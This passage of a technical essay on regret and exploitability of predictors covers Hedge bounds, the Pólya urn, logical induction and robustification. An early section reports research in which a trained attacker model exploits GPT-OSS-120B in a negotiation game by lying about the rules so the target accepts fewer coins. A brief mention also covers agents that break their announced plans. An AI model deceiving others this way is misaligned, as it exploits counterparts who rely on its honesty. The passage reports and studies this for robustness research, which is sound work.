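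Researchers have since applied the method to language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game splits the coins in proportion to the requests. After every round, both players see the hands and the requests.

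The attacker was Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and the target was a frozen GPT-OSS-120B running at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the attacker began to exploit the target. Averaged over three training runs, its reward then kept rising while the target's fell. It did this partly by lying about the rules. When it had scissors against rock, the attacker would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the paper's printed example, it focused on arithmetic and didn't consider whether the claim was false.

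A similar attack on GPT-5 nano began to work after about 150 steps, and the gap in rewards kept growing. Piche and colleagues ran this attack only once because access cost about $300. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would have exposed the lie.

The same kind of attacker failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action when it turns out better than usual for the agent. Advantage Alignment also strengthens actions that help the other player if the agent's own recent results have been good, and actions that hurt the other player if those results have been bad. The trained agents tend to cooperate until the other player gets greedy, then retaliate until it cooperates again. Over eight runs, attackers trained against frozen agents of this kind couldn't earn more by exploiting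 them and learned to cooperate.

The contrast with GPT-OSS-120B is evidence that the training helped, because the same learning method found a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B but not in the Advantage Alignment agents. But the test only rules out attacks that this attacker could find. The attack on the Advantage Alignment agents took about 12 hours per run on one graphics processor, compared with about 56 hours against GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is larger and slower to run, so the hours don't show which attacker got more practice. Also, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended with greedy agents, which are hard to exploit too but give up the benefits of cooperation.

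### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

Trust-and-Split is not a zero-sum game. Two players who always let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins earn an average of 50 each per round, while two who always ask for everything earn 27.5. So "exploitation" here can't mean earning less than the value of a zero-sum game. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games.

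One way to measure exploitability is to compare what a player earns with the most it can guarantee alone. A player who always asks for ten coins gets at least five, whatever the other player does. Five coins are worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained one set of agents to maximise the two players' total reward. Against greedy agents, these earned 17.5 per round, 10 less than the guarantee. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 against greedy agents, 1.3 less than the guarantee.

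In this game, a test for regret and a test for exploitation could rank the same two agents in opposite orders. When both players cooperate perfectly, they each earn 50. If one of them had asked for ten coins in every round while the other's requests stayed the same, that player would have earned 100 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 52.5. Cooperation therefore has a regret of 2.5 per round. If both players always ask for everything, neither could have done better with any other fixed request, so their regret is zero. Yet they each earn only 27.5, little more than half what the cooperating players earn.

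Exploitability is also measured as the difference in payoff between two kinds of agents. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of various games in which they announced their plans before acting. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, some models treated the announcements as commitments and others ignored them. Gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

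A payoff gap can fail to show losses that everyone shares. In a game where five diners split the bill equally, groups of only GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive dishes and earned 2.00 each. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents mostly ordered cheap dishes and earned 2.99 each. There was no gap between the GPT-5.2 agents, but each earned about a third less than it could have in a cooperative group.

### Tracking regret over many rounds

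A tester can measure regret without finding the best possible opponent, by running the decision maker on a chosen set of sequences and tracking how total regret grows. If the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, average regret stays above some fixed level, and if it grows more slowly than that, average regret tends to zero. The measured regret is a lower bound on the worst case, since another sequence may produce more.

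A finite test can't show what happens in the limit, so researchers look for a trend. One check is to count how often average regret falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, at least 18 falls in 24 steps would happen only about 1% of the time, so a result like that suggests a real decline. Another is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of total regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds. A slope of 1 means regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and a slope of one half matches the growth Hedge guarantees.

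Both checks can pass a decision maker who fails in the long run. Suppose the opponent always sends a 1, and the decision maker guesses 0 in the first round and flips fair coins afterward. Expected total regret after $t$ rounds is $(t+1)/2$, so average regret is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2t}$$

Average regret falls in every round here, so over 25 rounds it passes the counting check with 24 falls out of 24. The fitted slope is about 0.84, which is below 1. But average regret approaches one half rather than zero. A longer test would bring the slope closer to 1, and it would be safer to check the level of regret as well as its direction.

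*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured regret in language models. In the main setting, the model learned after each round what loss every action would have produced. The tests included losses that changed arbitrarily, losses that followed a pattern, and repeated games between models. In a large share of these cases, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed to achieve this in some simple cases.

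The failures carry more weight than the successes. Low regret is a promise about every sequence, so a single sequence with steadily growing regret is enough to refute it, while any number of good results leaves other sequences untested. Park and colleagues are careful about this, and write that they don't aim to settle whether language models have low regret in general. (They also propose a training loss to fix the failures.)

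GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its failures are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that newer models respond better to what they have seen, at least in the smallest games. But a random opponent is much easier to do well against than one who picks each state to cause regret. The attacks on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano involve a hostile opponent, but they measure reward in a game where higher reward can come with higher regret. None of these results shows whether a current model's regret would keep shrinking against an opponent who had studied it.

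These tests again evaluate an agent. The model outputs a choice or probabilities over its own actions, not a forecast of the next state. To test a predictor, a tester would have to add a decision rule, and the result would depend on both the predictor and the rule. If the rule is a deterministic best response, no test is necessary, because Lemma 2.2 already shows that regret can reach one half.

### Arbitrage against a forecaster's own answers

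Arbitrage tests apply directly to predictors, without a decision rule or game. The tester asks a predictor two or more related questions and checks whether its probabilities are consistent. If they aren't, a trader betting at those probabilities could guarantee a profit.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and, asked separately, a 45% chance that it will not. A trader sells a contract on each answer, for 60 cents and 45 cents, and collects $1.05. The trader will have to pay out a dollar on exactly one of the contracts, and so keeps 5 cents. The trader doesn't need an opinion about the bill or to know how the forecaster works.

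*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports an arbitrage metric that puts a number on this kind of mistake. A common way to define the guaranteed profit uses logarithms. If a trader moves the price of an outcome from $p$ to $q$ and the outcome happens, the trader gains $\ln(q/p)$. Let the forecaster give probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to $q$ and $1-q$, which are consistent, and picks $q$ so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That profit is

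$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

It is zero when $a+b=1$ and grows roughly with the square of the mismatch.

On forecasting questions from a news data set, GPT-4o-mini scored an average of 0.036 on the negation check and violated it in 43% of cases. A forecaster who gave an event a 50% chance and its negation 68.5% would lose 0.036 on the logarithmic scale. Rewording a question without changing its meaning led to smaller violations, with an average score of 0.013 and violations in 27% of cases. A score of 0.013 is equivalent to answering 50% to one wording and about 61% to the other.

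The researchers then adjusted the forecasts for each question and its negation to make them more consistent with each other, and repeated the adjustment up to four times.

| Corrections applied | Negation: average score | Negation: share of violations | Rewording: average score | Rewording: share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 43% | 0.013 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.012 | 33% | 0.012 | 36% |
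| 2 | 0.007 | 22% | 0.008 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 11% | 0.006 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.004 | 9% | 0.005 | 17% |

A single correction cut the average profit on the negation check by two thirds but raised the share of violations on reworded questions from 27% to 36%. Results on both checks improved with more corrections. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the numbers for a current forecaster could be quite different.

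An arbitrage test, like a trained attacker, gives a lower bound on exploitability. It measures the profit available from the questions the tester compared, and other combinations might reveal more. A larger limitation is that consistent forecasts can still lose a lot of money. The constant model's probabilities for a 1 and a 0 always add up to one, so it passes the negation check, yet a market maker who uses them as prices loses 67 cents a round to a trader who controls the next bit.

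## Why is low regret proposed as the target?

Trained attackers, arbitrage checks and matches against strong programs can expose a weakness, but none can rule one out. A regret bound limits the loss against every opponent. Mohri and colleagues therefore want predictors that guide decisions to be *low-regret models*. A predictor is a low-regret model if, for every sequence of states, the regret of quantal best responses to it at temperature $1/\sqrt{T}$ tends to zero as the game's length $T$ grows.

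### A bound that holds for every sequence

An accurate predictor protects the decision maker only if the states come from the source it learned. Hedge's bound has no such condition, and the proof shows why. Let $W_t=\sum_a \exp(\lambda G_{a,t})$ be the total weight of the $K$ actions after round $t$, where $G_{a,t}$ is what action $a$ would have earned so far. The weight starts at $K$ and ends at no less than the weight of the best action, so

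$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \ge\ \lambda\max_a G_{a,T}-\ln K$$

In each round, the total weight grows by a factor that depends on what Hedge earns. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\ln\sum_a\pi_t(a)\,e^{\lambda U(a,\theta_t)}\ \le\ \lambda\sum_a\pi_t(a)\,U(a,\theta_t)+\frac{\lambda^2}{8}$$

Summing over the rounds and combining the two inequalities shows that total regret is at most $\ln K/\lambda+\lambda T/8$. Minimizing this over $\lambda$ and dividing by $T$ gives the bound of $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$ per round. Each step holds for any $\theta_t$, so the bound holds whether the states come from the weather, a coin or a rival who knows the rule.

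Park and colleagues therefore describe regret as a measure of robustness to arbitrary environments. But the bound assumes a finite list of actions, payoffs within a known range, and randomness that the opponent can't see in advance. It also assumes that the decision maker can work out after each round what every action would have earned.

### From regret to the value of the game

Low regret is enough to prevent serious exploitation in a zero-sum game. It only requires a player to do about as well as the best fixed action, which sounds like a modest goal because always guessing the same bit is a poor strategy.

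Let $v$ be the value of the game and $\sigma$ a safe strategy, meaning a randomised choice of action that earns at least $v$ on average against every state. If the decision maker had played $\sigma$ in every round, it would have earned at least $v$ per round, because it earns that much against each state separately. The average payoff of $\sigma$ is also a weighted average of what the fixed actions would have earned, and the best of them must do at least as well as the weighted average. Therefore

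$$\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(a,\theta_t)\ \ge\ v$$

Regret is the gap between the left-hand side and the decision maker's own average payoff, so

$$\text{average payoff}\ \ge\ v-R_{\text{ext}}$$

In the guessing game, $v$ is one half. Over 1,024 rounds, tuned Hedge has regret of at most 0.018 per round, so its expected score is at least 0.48 per round, or about 493 points in total. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected score is at least 0.494 per round. These bounds hold even against an opponent who knows the decision maker uses Hedge and has unlimited computing power. The actual score also depends on luck, with a standard deviation of at most 16 points over 1,024 rounds.

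The argument uses only the decision maker's payoffs, so it also holds when the game isn't zero-sum. Then $v$ is the most that the decision maker can guarantee alone, which may be much less than they could get by cooperating. The opponent may also gain by steering a low-regret learner, though the learner still gets its guaranteed minimum.

### What the safe strategy gives up

If the only aim were to avoid exploitation, the decision maker could play $\sigma$. In the guessing game that means flipping a fair coin, which earns slightly more than Hedge's guarantee and needs no predictor.

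The drawback of coin flips is that they earn one half per round against everyone. Suppose 70% of the bits are 1s, because the opponent is careless or nobody is choosing the bits to cause harm. Always guessing 1 would earn 0.7 per round, so Hedge earns at least 0.68 per round over 1,024 rounds. In expectation, Hedge does at most 0.018 per round worse than coin flips, and it does better if the more common bit makes up more than 51.8% of the sequence.

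This tradeoff is worse in short games. Over ten rounds, the bound on Hedge's regret is 0.19, and a player facing a skilled opponent would do better to flip coins.

A rule with low regret is also only guaranteed to exploit one kind of predictability. If the bits alternate perfectly, each fixed guess is right only half the time, so a rule can have low regret without using the pattern, even though an accurate predictor would get every bit right.

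### A predictor that meets the standard

Mohri and colleagues show that a very simple predictor can provide the same protection as Hedge. This isn't obvious, because Hedge chooses actions directly and makes no forecast.

Imagine an urn that starts with one ball for each possible state. After each round, someone adds a ball for the state that occurred. The *Pólya urn model*, named after the mathematician George Pólya, forecasts each state with a probability equal to its share of the balls. With $|\Theta|$ possible states, the forecast for round $t$ is

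$$M(\theta)=\frac{1+n_{t-1}(\theta)}{|\Theta|+t-1}$$

where $n_{t-1}(\theta)$ is the number of times that $\theta$ has occurred so far. After the bits 1, 1, 0, the urn holds three balls for 1 and two for 0, so the forecast for a 1 is 60%. The starting balls ensure that the model has a forecast for the first round and never gives any state a probability of zero.

Lemma 2.3 of Mohri and colleagues says that quantal best responses to this model have low regret. The proof begins with the expected payoff of action $a$ under the forecast:

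$$\sum_\theta M(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)=\frac{\sum_\theta U(a,\theta)+\sum_\theta n_{t-1}(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)}{|\Theta|+t-1}$$

The first sum in the numerator doesn't depend on what has happened, so call it $C(a)$. The second adds up the payoff of $a$ against every past state, which is exactly the total $G_{a,t-1}$ that Hedge keeps track of. The expected payoff is therefore

$$\frac{C(a)+G_{a,t-1}}{|\Theta|+t-1}$$

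The quantal best response divides this by the temperature $\eta$ and takes the exponential:

$$\pi_t(a)\propto\exp\big(\lambda_t\,[\,C(a)+G_{a,t-1}\,]\big),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{1}{\eta\,(|\Theta|+t-1)}$$

This is Hedge with two changes. First, it adds a term $C(a)$, which acts like one imaginary round for each state at the start. Its effect on average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, and in the guessing game it equals 1 for both guesses, so it cancels out. Second, the learning rate $\lambda_t$ falls over time. In a game of 1,024 rounds, the temperature is 1/32, so the rate starts at 16 and ends at about 0.031. Mohri and colleagues run their own version of Hedge at a fixed rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is also about 0.031 here.

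The earlier proof still works with a falling rate. For payoffs between 0 and 1, and leaving aside $C(a)$, it gives

$$\text{total regret}\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\lambda_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t$$

For 1,024 bits, the two terms are about 22.2 and 26.0 points, or 0.047 per round together. The decision maker is therefore guaranteed an expected score of at least 0.45 per round, compared with 0.48 for tuned Hedge. The bound in Lemma 2.3 still tends to zero, but it is of order $(\ln T+\ln K)/\sqrt{T}$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ because the sum of the learning rates grows like $\sqrt{T}\ln T$.

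A deterministic best responder to the urn still scores 0 on alternating bits, but the quantal response scores much higher. The table shows expected total scores over 1,024 rounds, where the best responder breaks ties by guessing 0.

| Opponent's bits | Best fixed guess | Coin flips | Tuned Hedge | Best response to the urn | Quantal best response to the urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 1,024 | 512 | 1,014.3 | 1,023 | 1,023.5 |
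| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 512 | 512 | 502.6 | 0 | 492.7 |
| 512 0s, then 512 1s | 512 | 512 | 511.5 | 512 | 532.0 |

In the alternating sequence, neither bit ever leads by more than one occurrence. Near the end of the game, that lead moves the quantal response only to about 51/49, so the opponent gains little by sending the other bit. Early in the game, the same lead makes the response almost deterministic, and most of the 19-point loss comes from those early rounds.

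In the last row, a predictor that knew about the switch halfway through would have scored 1,024, almost twice the highest score in that row. The urn ignores the order of the states, so it usually forecasts poorly. Lemma 2.3 proves that low regret and next-token prediction are compatible, but it doesn't provide a predictor that anyone would want to use alone.

### Accuracy, equilibrium play and training against attackers

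Accuracy is the usual target, and it can be far more useful than low regret when the data are a good guide to the future. But accuracy doesn't limit losses against an opponent, so low regret is proposed as a minimum standard in addition to accuracy.

In a zero-sum game, equilibrium play is the same as the safe strategy, but in other games it may guarantee nothing. Suppose two people each choose one of two cafés every day, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to always go to the first café, and another for both to always go to the second. If one person follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they both get 0 every day. A low-regret learner paired with someone who always goes to the other café would soon switch.

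Low regret is also a practical way to approach equilibrium. If both players in a zero-sum game have average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, then each player's average strategy guarantees a payoff within $2\varepsilon$ of the game's value. The poker algorithm CFR+ relies on this. The average strategies approach equilibrium even if the strategies in individual rounds keep changing.

A developer could instead train a model against known attackers. Go programs that had trained against one attack still lost to newly trained attackers. Hedge's bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a list of attacks. But attack training works in games that have too many complete strategies to run Hedge over them. For example, 30 yes-or-no decisions give about a billion possible plans. Hedge's bound would be only about 5.5 times as large as with two actions, but a direct implementation would have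 to store and update a weight for each plan. Attack training can also teach a model to ignore a planted news story, which a bound on regret doesn't require.

### Traders with limited computing power

Researchers who study reasoning under limited computing power arrived at a similar standard while working on a different problem. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so the theory gives no guidance on how to bet on a mathematical claim before checking the proof.

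*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes in full the trading test that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* presents more briefly. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, the reasoner posts its prices, and traders place their orders. A trader's strategy for day $n$ must be computable in time polynomial in $n$.

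Whether a trader exploits the reasoner depends on the net value of the trader's holdings on each day, under every assignment of truth values that is logically consistent with the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. For example, if the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the worst possible valuation is a loss of $4.50 on day 9. From day 10 onward every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit is 50 cents times the number of days, which grows forever. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

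Like external regret, the logical induction criterion compares the reasoner or decision maker with a whole class of simple rivals, without assuming a probability distribution over what happens. But its class of rivals is much larger. External regret considers only $K$ fixed actions, while logical induction covers every efficient trading strategy, including those that respond to patterns and past prices. For example, if an efficient trader could profit from a pattern of alternating bits, a logical inductor would have to learn that pattern.

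The two criteria also limit different quantities. Low regret allows total regret to grow without limit as long as the average per round tends to zero. Hedge's bound on total regret, for example, is 19 points after 1,024 rounds and 188 after 102,400. Logical induction is stricter in this respect, because a trader whose profit grew like that, with a limited risk of loss, would exploit the reasoner. But it gives no figure for the ceiling on a trader's profit or for how long the reasoner may take to learn, whereas Hedge's bound gives a number for every length of game. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

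Another difference is that Hedge randomises to prevent an opponent from exploiting a sudden switch at 50/50, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues require every order to change continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could win at any price on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. The same strategy defeats a market maker when the trader controls the next bit. With continuous orders, a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must trade nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price. Real traders can see an exact price and act on it, so a market maker shouldn't count on this protection.

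### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends these ideas from beliefs to choices. In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives one between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward.

Their criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, the agent must have evidence for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent itself estimates. It must have followed the hypothesis's recommendations many times, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

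Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's reward estimates must therefore be at least 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating its rewards, they must also average at least 0.5.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again later.

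Like external regret, the criterion measures an agent against a set of alternatives and only by long-run results. The main difference is that external regret counts what an alternative would have earned in every round, while this criterion counts only the rounds in which the agent followed that alternative. It leaves rewards undefined for options the agent didn't choose.

For Oesterheld and colleagues this is an advantage. In their example, an agent chooses between two options. The first pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.5, the most a deterministic agent can get. But its external regret is also 0.5, because the second option "would have" paid 1. An agent must randomize to have low external regret here, and they find it implausible that rationality should require this.

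In another of their examples, both options give a higher reward if the agent is more likely to choose the first. Always choosing the first gives a reward of 0.75 and a regret of 0.25, while always choosing the second gives a reward of 0.25 and no regret. Minimising regret therefore minimises the reward. In both examples the rewards depend on the agent's decision rule, and external regret does not account for this dependence.

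This approach protects the agent much less against an opponent. In the guessing game, an agent can test "guess 1" only in rounds when it guesses 1. If the opponent anticipates those rounds and sends a 0 in each, the hypothesis fails every test, and the agent may reject it. Hedge would also count the rounds in which the agent guessed 0 and a 1 came up.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents earn at least what the best single action guarantees in the worst case, which is zero in the guessing game. Their Theorem 5 implies that two agents who both meet this criterion can settle into play in which the guesser is right only about 1% of the time. The guesser's regret would then be at least 0.49. External regret is therefore a better standard than their criterion for protecting a predictor from exploitation.

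### When the decision maker can't see every payoff

The rewards of untried options may be well defined but unobserved. If a fish wholesaler orders 100 fish and sells 80, it knows the demand and can calculate what any other order would have earned. But if it orders 80 and sells out, it knows only that demand was at least 80. It can't tell what an order of 100 would have earned, so it can't properly update Hedge's weights or know which ball to add to the Pólya urn.

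Park and colleagues call the two cases *full-information feedback*, where the decision maker learns the payoff of every action, and *bandit feedback*, where it learns only the payoff of the action it took. Mohri and colleagues limit their results to full-information feedback and argue that bandit problems don't fit next-token prediction.

Low regret is still possible with bandit feedback, but it takes much longer. The standard method divides each observed cost by the probability of the action that produced it. If an action has a cost of 0.6 and the decision maker picks it with probability 0.2, the method records 3 when the action is picked and 0 otherwise. The average is $0.2\times3=0.6$, the true cost, but the individual records are very noisy. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound the per-round pseudo-regret of Exp3, a method of this kind, by $\sqrt{2K\ln K/T}$.

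With 100 possible order sizes and 1,024 rounds, Hedge's bound is 0.047, while Exp3's is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee. Exp3 would need about 410,000 rounds to reach 0.047. A planner who orders once a day doesn't have that many rounds and would probably do better to pay for information, for example by deliberately ordering too much on some days.

### When one loss is enough

An average over many rounds can hide a single disaster. Suppose a firm has capital of 100 and chooses in each round between staying out of the market and making a trade. The trade usually earns 1 but loses 100 in a crash. Hedge starts with equal weights, so if the crash comes in the first round, the firm has a 50% chance of going bankrupt. Compared with staying out, the expected loss is 50, which is only 0.005 per round over 10,000 rounds. This average assumes that the firm could still play the other 9,999 rounds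 after going bankrupt.

A longer game doesn't solve this problem, because the total regret that the bound permits keeps rising even as the average falls. Payoffs in this example span a range of 101, so Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is about 0.59 per round, or 5,900 in total, which is 59 times the firm's capital.

Mohri and colleagues assume payoffs between −1 and 1. If one unit is a tiny part of the firm's capital, a single bad round does little harm, but if it is the whole capital, the firm can lose everything in one round even when its average regret is low.

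Counting payoffs as changes in the logarithm of capital gives large losses more weight, but bankruptcy then has a payoff of minus infinity, so Hedge's bound no longer applies. The firm would first have to limit its stakes, for example so that no trade can gain or lose more than 10% of its current capital. Hedge then guarantees that, after 1,024 rounds, the expected logarithm of the firm's capital is at most about 3.8 below what it would have been had the firm stayed out. The firm's typical capital could still shrink to about 1/44 of its starting value. A firm that can't afford such a loss needs a separate limit on its total losses.

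## Can a predictor be made low-regret without losing its accuracy?

The Pólya urn leads to low regret but ignores the order of events, while a trained model may forecast well and still lose badly to an opponent. To get both low regret and accurate forecasts, Mohri and colleagues turn a trained model into a low-regret model with almost the same distribution over sequences, as measured by TV distance. They call this *robustification* and prove that it works for any model whose forecasts can depend on the whole history. If forecasts can depend only on a fixed number of recent states, some models cannot be robustified.

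### Switching to the urn

Their method, Algorithm 1, keeps the trained model's forecasts until there is strong evidence that they are costing the decision maker too much. Imagine two players who face the same states. The model player gives quantal best responses to the trained model, and the urn player gives them to the Pólya urn, both at a temperature of $1/\sqrt T$. Before each forecast, the algorithm replays the history and calculates what each player would have earned. After $s$ rounds, the urn player's average lead is

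$$\text{lead}_s=\frac1s\sum_{r=1}^{s}\left[U(\pi^{\text{urn}}_r,\theta_r)-U(\pi^{\text{model}}_r,\theta_r)\right]$$

Mohri and colleagues write this as the model player's regret minus the urn player's. Both regrets use the same best fixed action as their baseline, so the baseline cancels out.

The algorithm outputs the model's forecast unless, after some past round $s$, the lead reached the threshold

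$$\frac{\ln K}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}}$$

where $K$ is the number of actions and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much evidence a switch requires. Once the lead has reached the threshold, the algorithm outputs the urn's forecast. It checks every past round each time, so the switch is permanent. The algorithm also needs to know the payoff function, since it has to calculate what both players earned.

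In a game of 1,024 bits with $\alpha=1$, the threshold for switching after $s$ rounds is about $0.022+10.5/\sqrt s$. It starts above 10 and stays above 1 for more than a hundred rounds. The lead in the guessing game can't exceed 1, so no switch can happen during those rounds.

If the model always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and an opponent sends only 1s, the model player earns almost nothing, while the urn player gets nearly every bit right. The urn player's lead reaches the threshold after 117 rounds. From then on, the decision maker follows the urn and guesses almost every bit correctly. Regret is about 0.11 per round, compared with almost 1 if the decision maker had kept using the original model.

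### Why regret stays low after a switch

The urn player has low regret over the whole game, whatever the opponent does. After a switch, the decision maker plays exactly as the urn player does, because the urn's counts include every state since the first round. The decision maker can therefore do worse than the urn player only before the switch.

Suppose the lead first reaches the threshold after round $\tau$. It was still below the threshold after round $\tau-1$, so the total number of points by which the decision maker has fallen behind is at most

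$$(\tau-1)\frac{\ln K}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{8(1+\alpha)(\tau-1)\ln T}+2$$

The 2 covers round $\tau$ itself, since payoffs in their setting lie between −1 and 1. The expression is largest when the switch comes at the very end, and the same limit holds if there is no switch. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$R_{\text{ext}}\ \le\ R_{\text{urn}}+\frac{\ln K}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{T}}+\frac2T$$

Every term tends to zero as $T$ grows, so the new model is a low-regret model.

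This is the first half of Theorem 3.1, but the theorem's statement has a mistake. It gives the regret as order $\ln(KT)/\sqrt T+\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\ln T}$, whose second term would grow with the length of the game. The proof correctly multiplies that term by $1/\sqrt T$ as well.

### Why a false switch is rare

The other half of the theorem limits how much the change affects forecasts on ordinary data. The original and robustified models give identical forecasts until a switch, so their distributions can differ only because of sequences that trigger one. The TV distance between them is therefore at most the probability that states drawn from the original model trigger a switch.

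If they do, the model's forecasts are right. The best response earns at least as much in expectation as any action the urn player can take, and the quantal best response falls short of the best response by at most $\ln K/\sqrt T$. So whatever has happened so far, the urn player can't expect to gain more than $\ln K/\sqrt T$ on the model player in the next round.

Subtract this allowance from the urn player's lead in every round. The result is a *supermartingale*, a running total whose next step has an expected value of at most zero. It can still rise through luck, but Azuma's inequality limits how far. Each step here falls within a range of width 4, so the probability that the total after $s$ rounds is at least $C$ is no more than

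$$\exp\left(-\frac{C^2}{8s}\right)$$

Multiplying the second term of the threshold by $s$ gives $C=\sqrt{8(1+\alpha)\,s\ln T}$. With this $C$, the probability of a false switch after any particular round is at most $T^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Summing over $T$ rounds, the probability of any false switch is at most $T^{-\alpha}$.

Mohri and colleagues also add up over the $K$ actions, which gives their stated bound:

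$$d_{TV}\le K\,T^{-\alpha}$$

The factor $K$ isn't necessary, because the lead doesn't depend on which fixed action is best.

The bound covers every possible model, so it can be extremely loose for a particular one. In the game of 1,024 bits, the constant model triggers a switch only if the 1s get more than 116 ahead of the 0s. If the bits come from a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, the chance that the 1s are ever $k$ ahead is $2^{-k}$, so the chance of a false switch is below one in $10^{34}$, compared with the general bound of 0.002.

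If the total variation distance between the source and the model is $\delta$, the probability of a switch can be up to $\delta$ higher on real data than on data sampled from the model. But the switch may not be a mistake, since it happens only if the urn player has earned much more than the model player.

### What the guarantee is worth in a short game

With 1,024 rounds, two actions and $\alpha=1$, the TV distance is at most $2/1{,}024$, or just under 0.002. On at least 99.8% of the sequences that the original model would generate, every forecast stays the same.

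The regret guarantee is much weaker. The threshold after the last round is about $0.022+0.329=0.351$, so the decision maker can end the game that far behind the urn player without a switch. The urn player's regret can be up to 0.047, so the decision maker's can be up to about 0.40. In the guessing game, this guarantees the decision maker an expected score of only 0.10 per round, compared with 0.45 for following the urn from the start.

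An opponent can exploit this against the constant model by repeating 1, 1, 0 for the whole game. The model player guesses 0 nearly every time and scores about 341, while always guessing 1 would have scored 683. The urn player's final lead is about 0.33, just below the threshold, so the algorithm never switches. Robustification therefore leaves the regret at 0.33 per round.

Mohri and colleagues' threshold allows for payoffs between −1 and 1. Payoffs in the guessing game cover only half that range, so the same proof would permit a final threshold of 0.19. The 1, 1, 0 pattern would trigger that lower threshold, but an opponent who sent slightly fewer 1s could still avoid it.

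Longer games help much more than adjusting $\alpha$:

| Rounds | Bound on TV distance | Threshold after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.016 |

In the shortest game, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound on TV distance to 0.06 but lowers the final threshold only to 0.31.

### How close is "exponentially close"?

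The paper's abstract describes the low-regret distribution as "exponentially close" to the original. But with a fixed $\alpha$, $K\,T^{-\alpha}$ shrinks only as a power of $T$, which is much slower than exponential. Letting $\alpha$ grow with the length of the game can reconcile the two statements, though this raises the bound on regret.

For example, $\alpha=\sqrt T/\ln T$ makes the bound on TV distance $K e^{-\sqrt T}$. The main term in the regret bound becomes

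$$\sqrt{\frac{8(\ln T+\sqrt T)}{T}}\approx\frac{2.8}{T^{1/4}}$$

This still tends to zero, but more slowly. Over a million rounds, the TV distance is at most about $2e^{-1000}$, and the main term in the regret bound is 0.09 instead of 0.015.

The proof no longer shows that regret tends to zero if the exponent is proportional to $T$. A TV distance of $K e^{-cT}$, for some fixed $c$, requires $\alpha=cT/\ln T$, so the threshold never falls below $\sqrt{8c}$. "Exponentially close" is therefore accurate for distances such as $e^{-\sqrt T}$ but not for $e^{-cT}$.

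### Other costs of the switch

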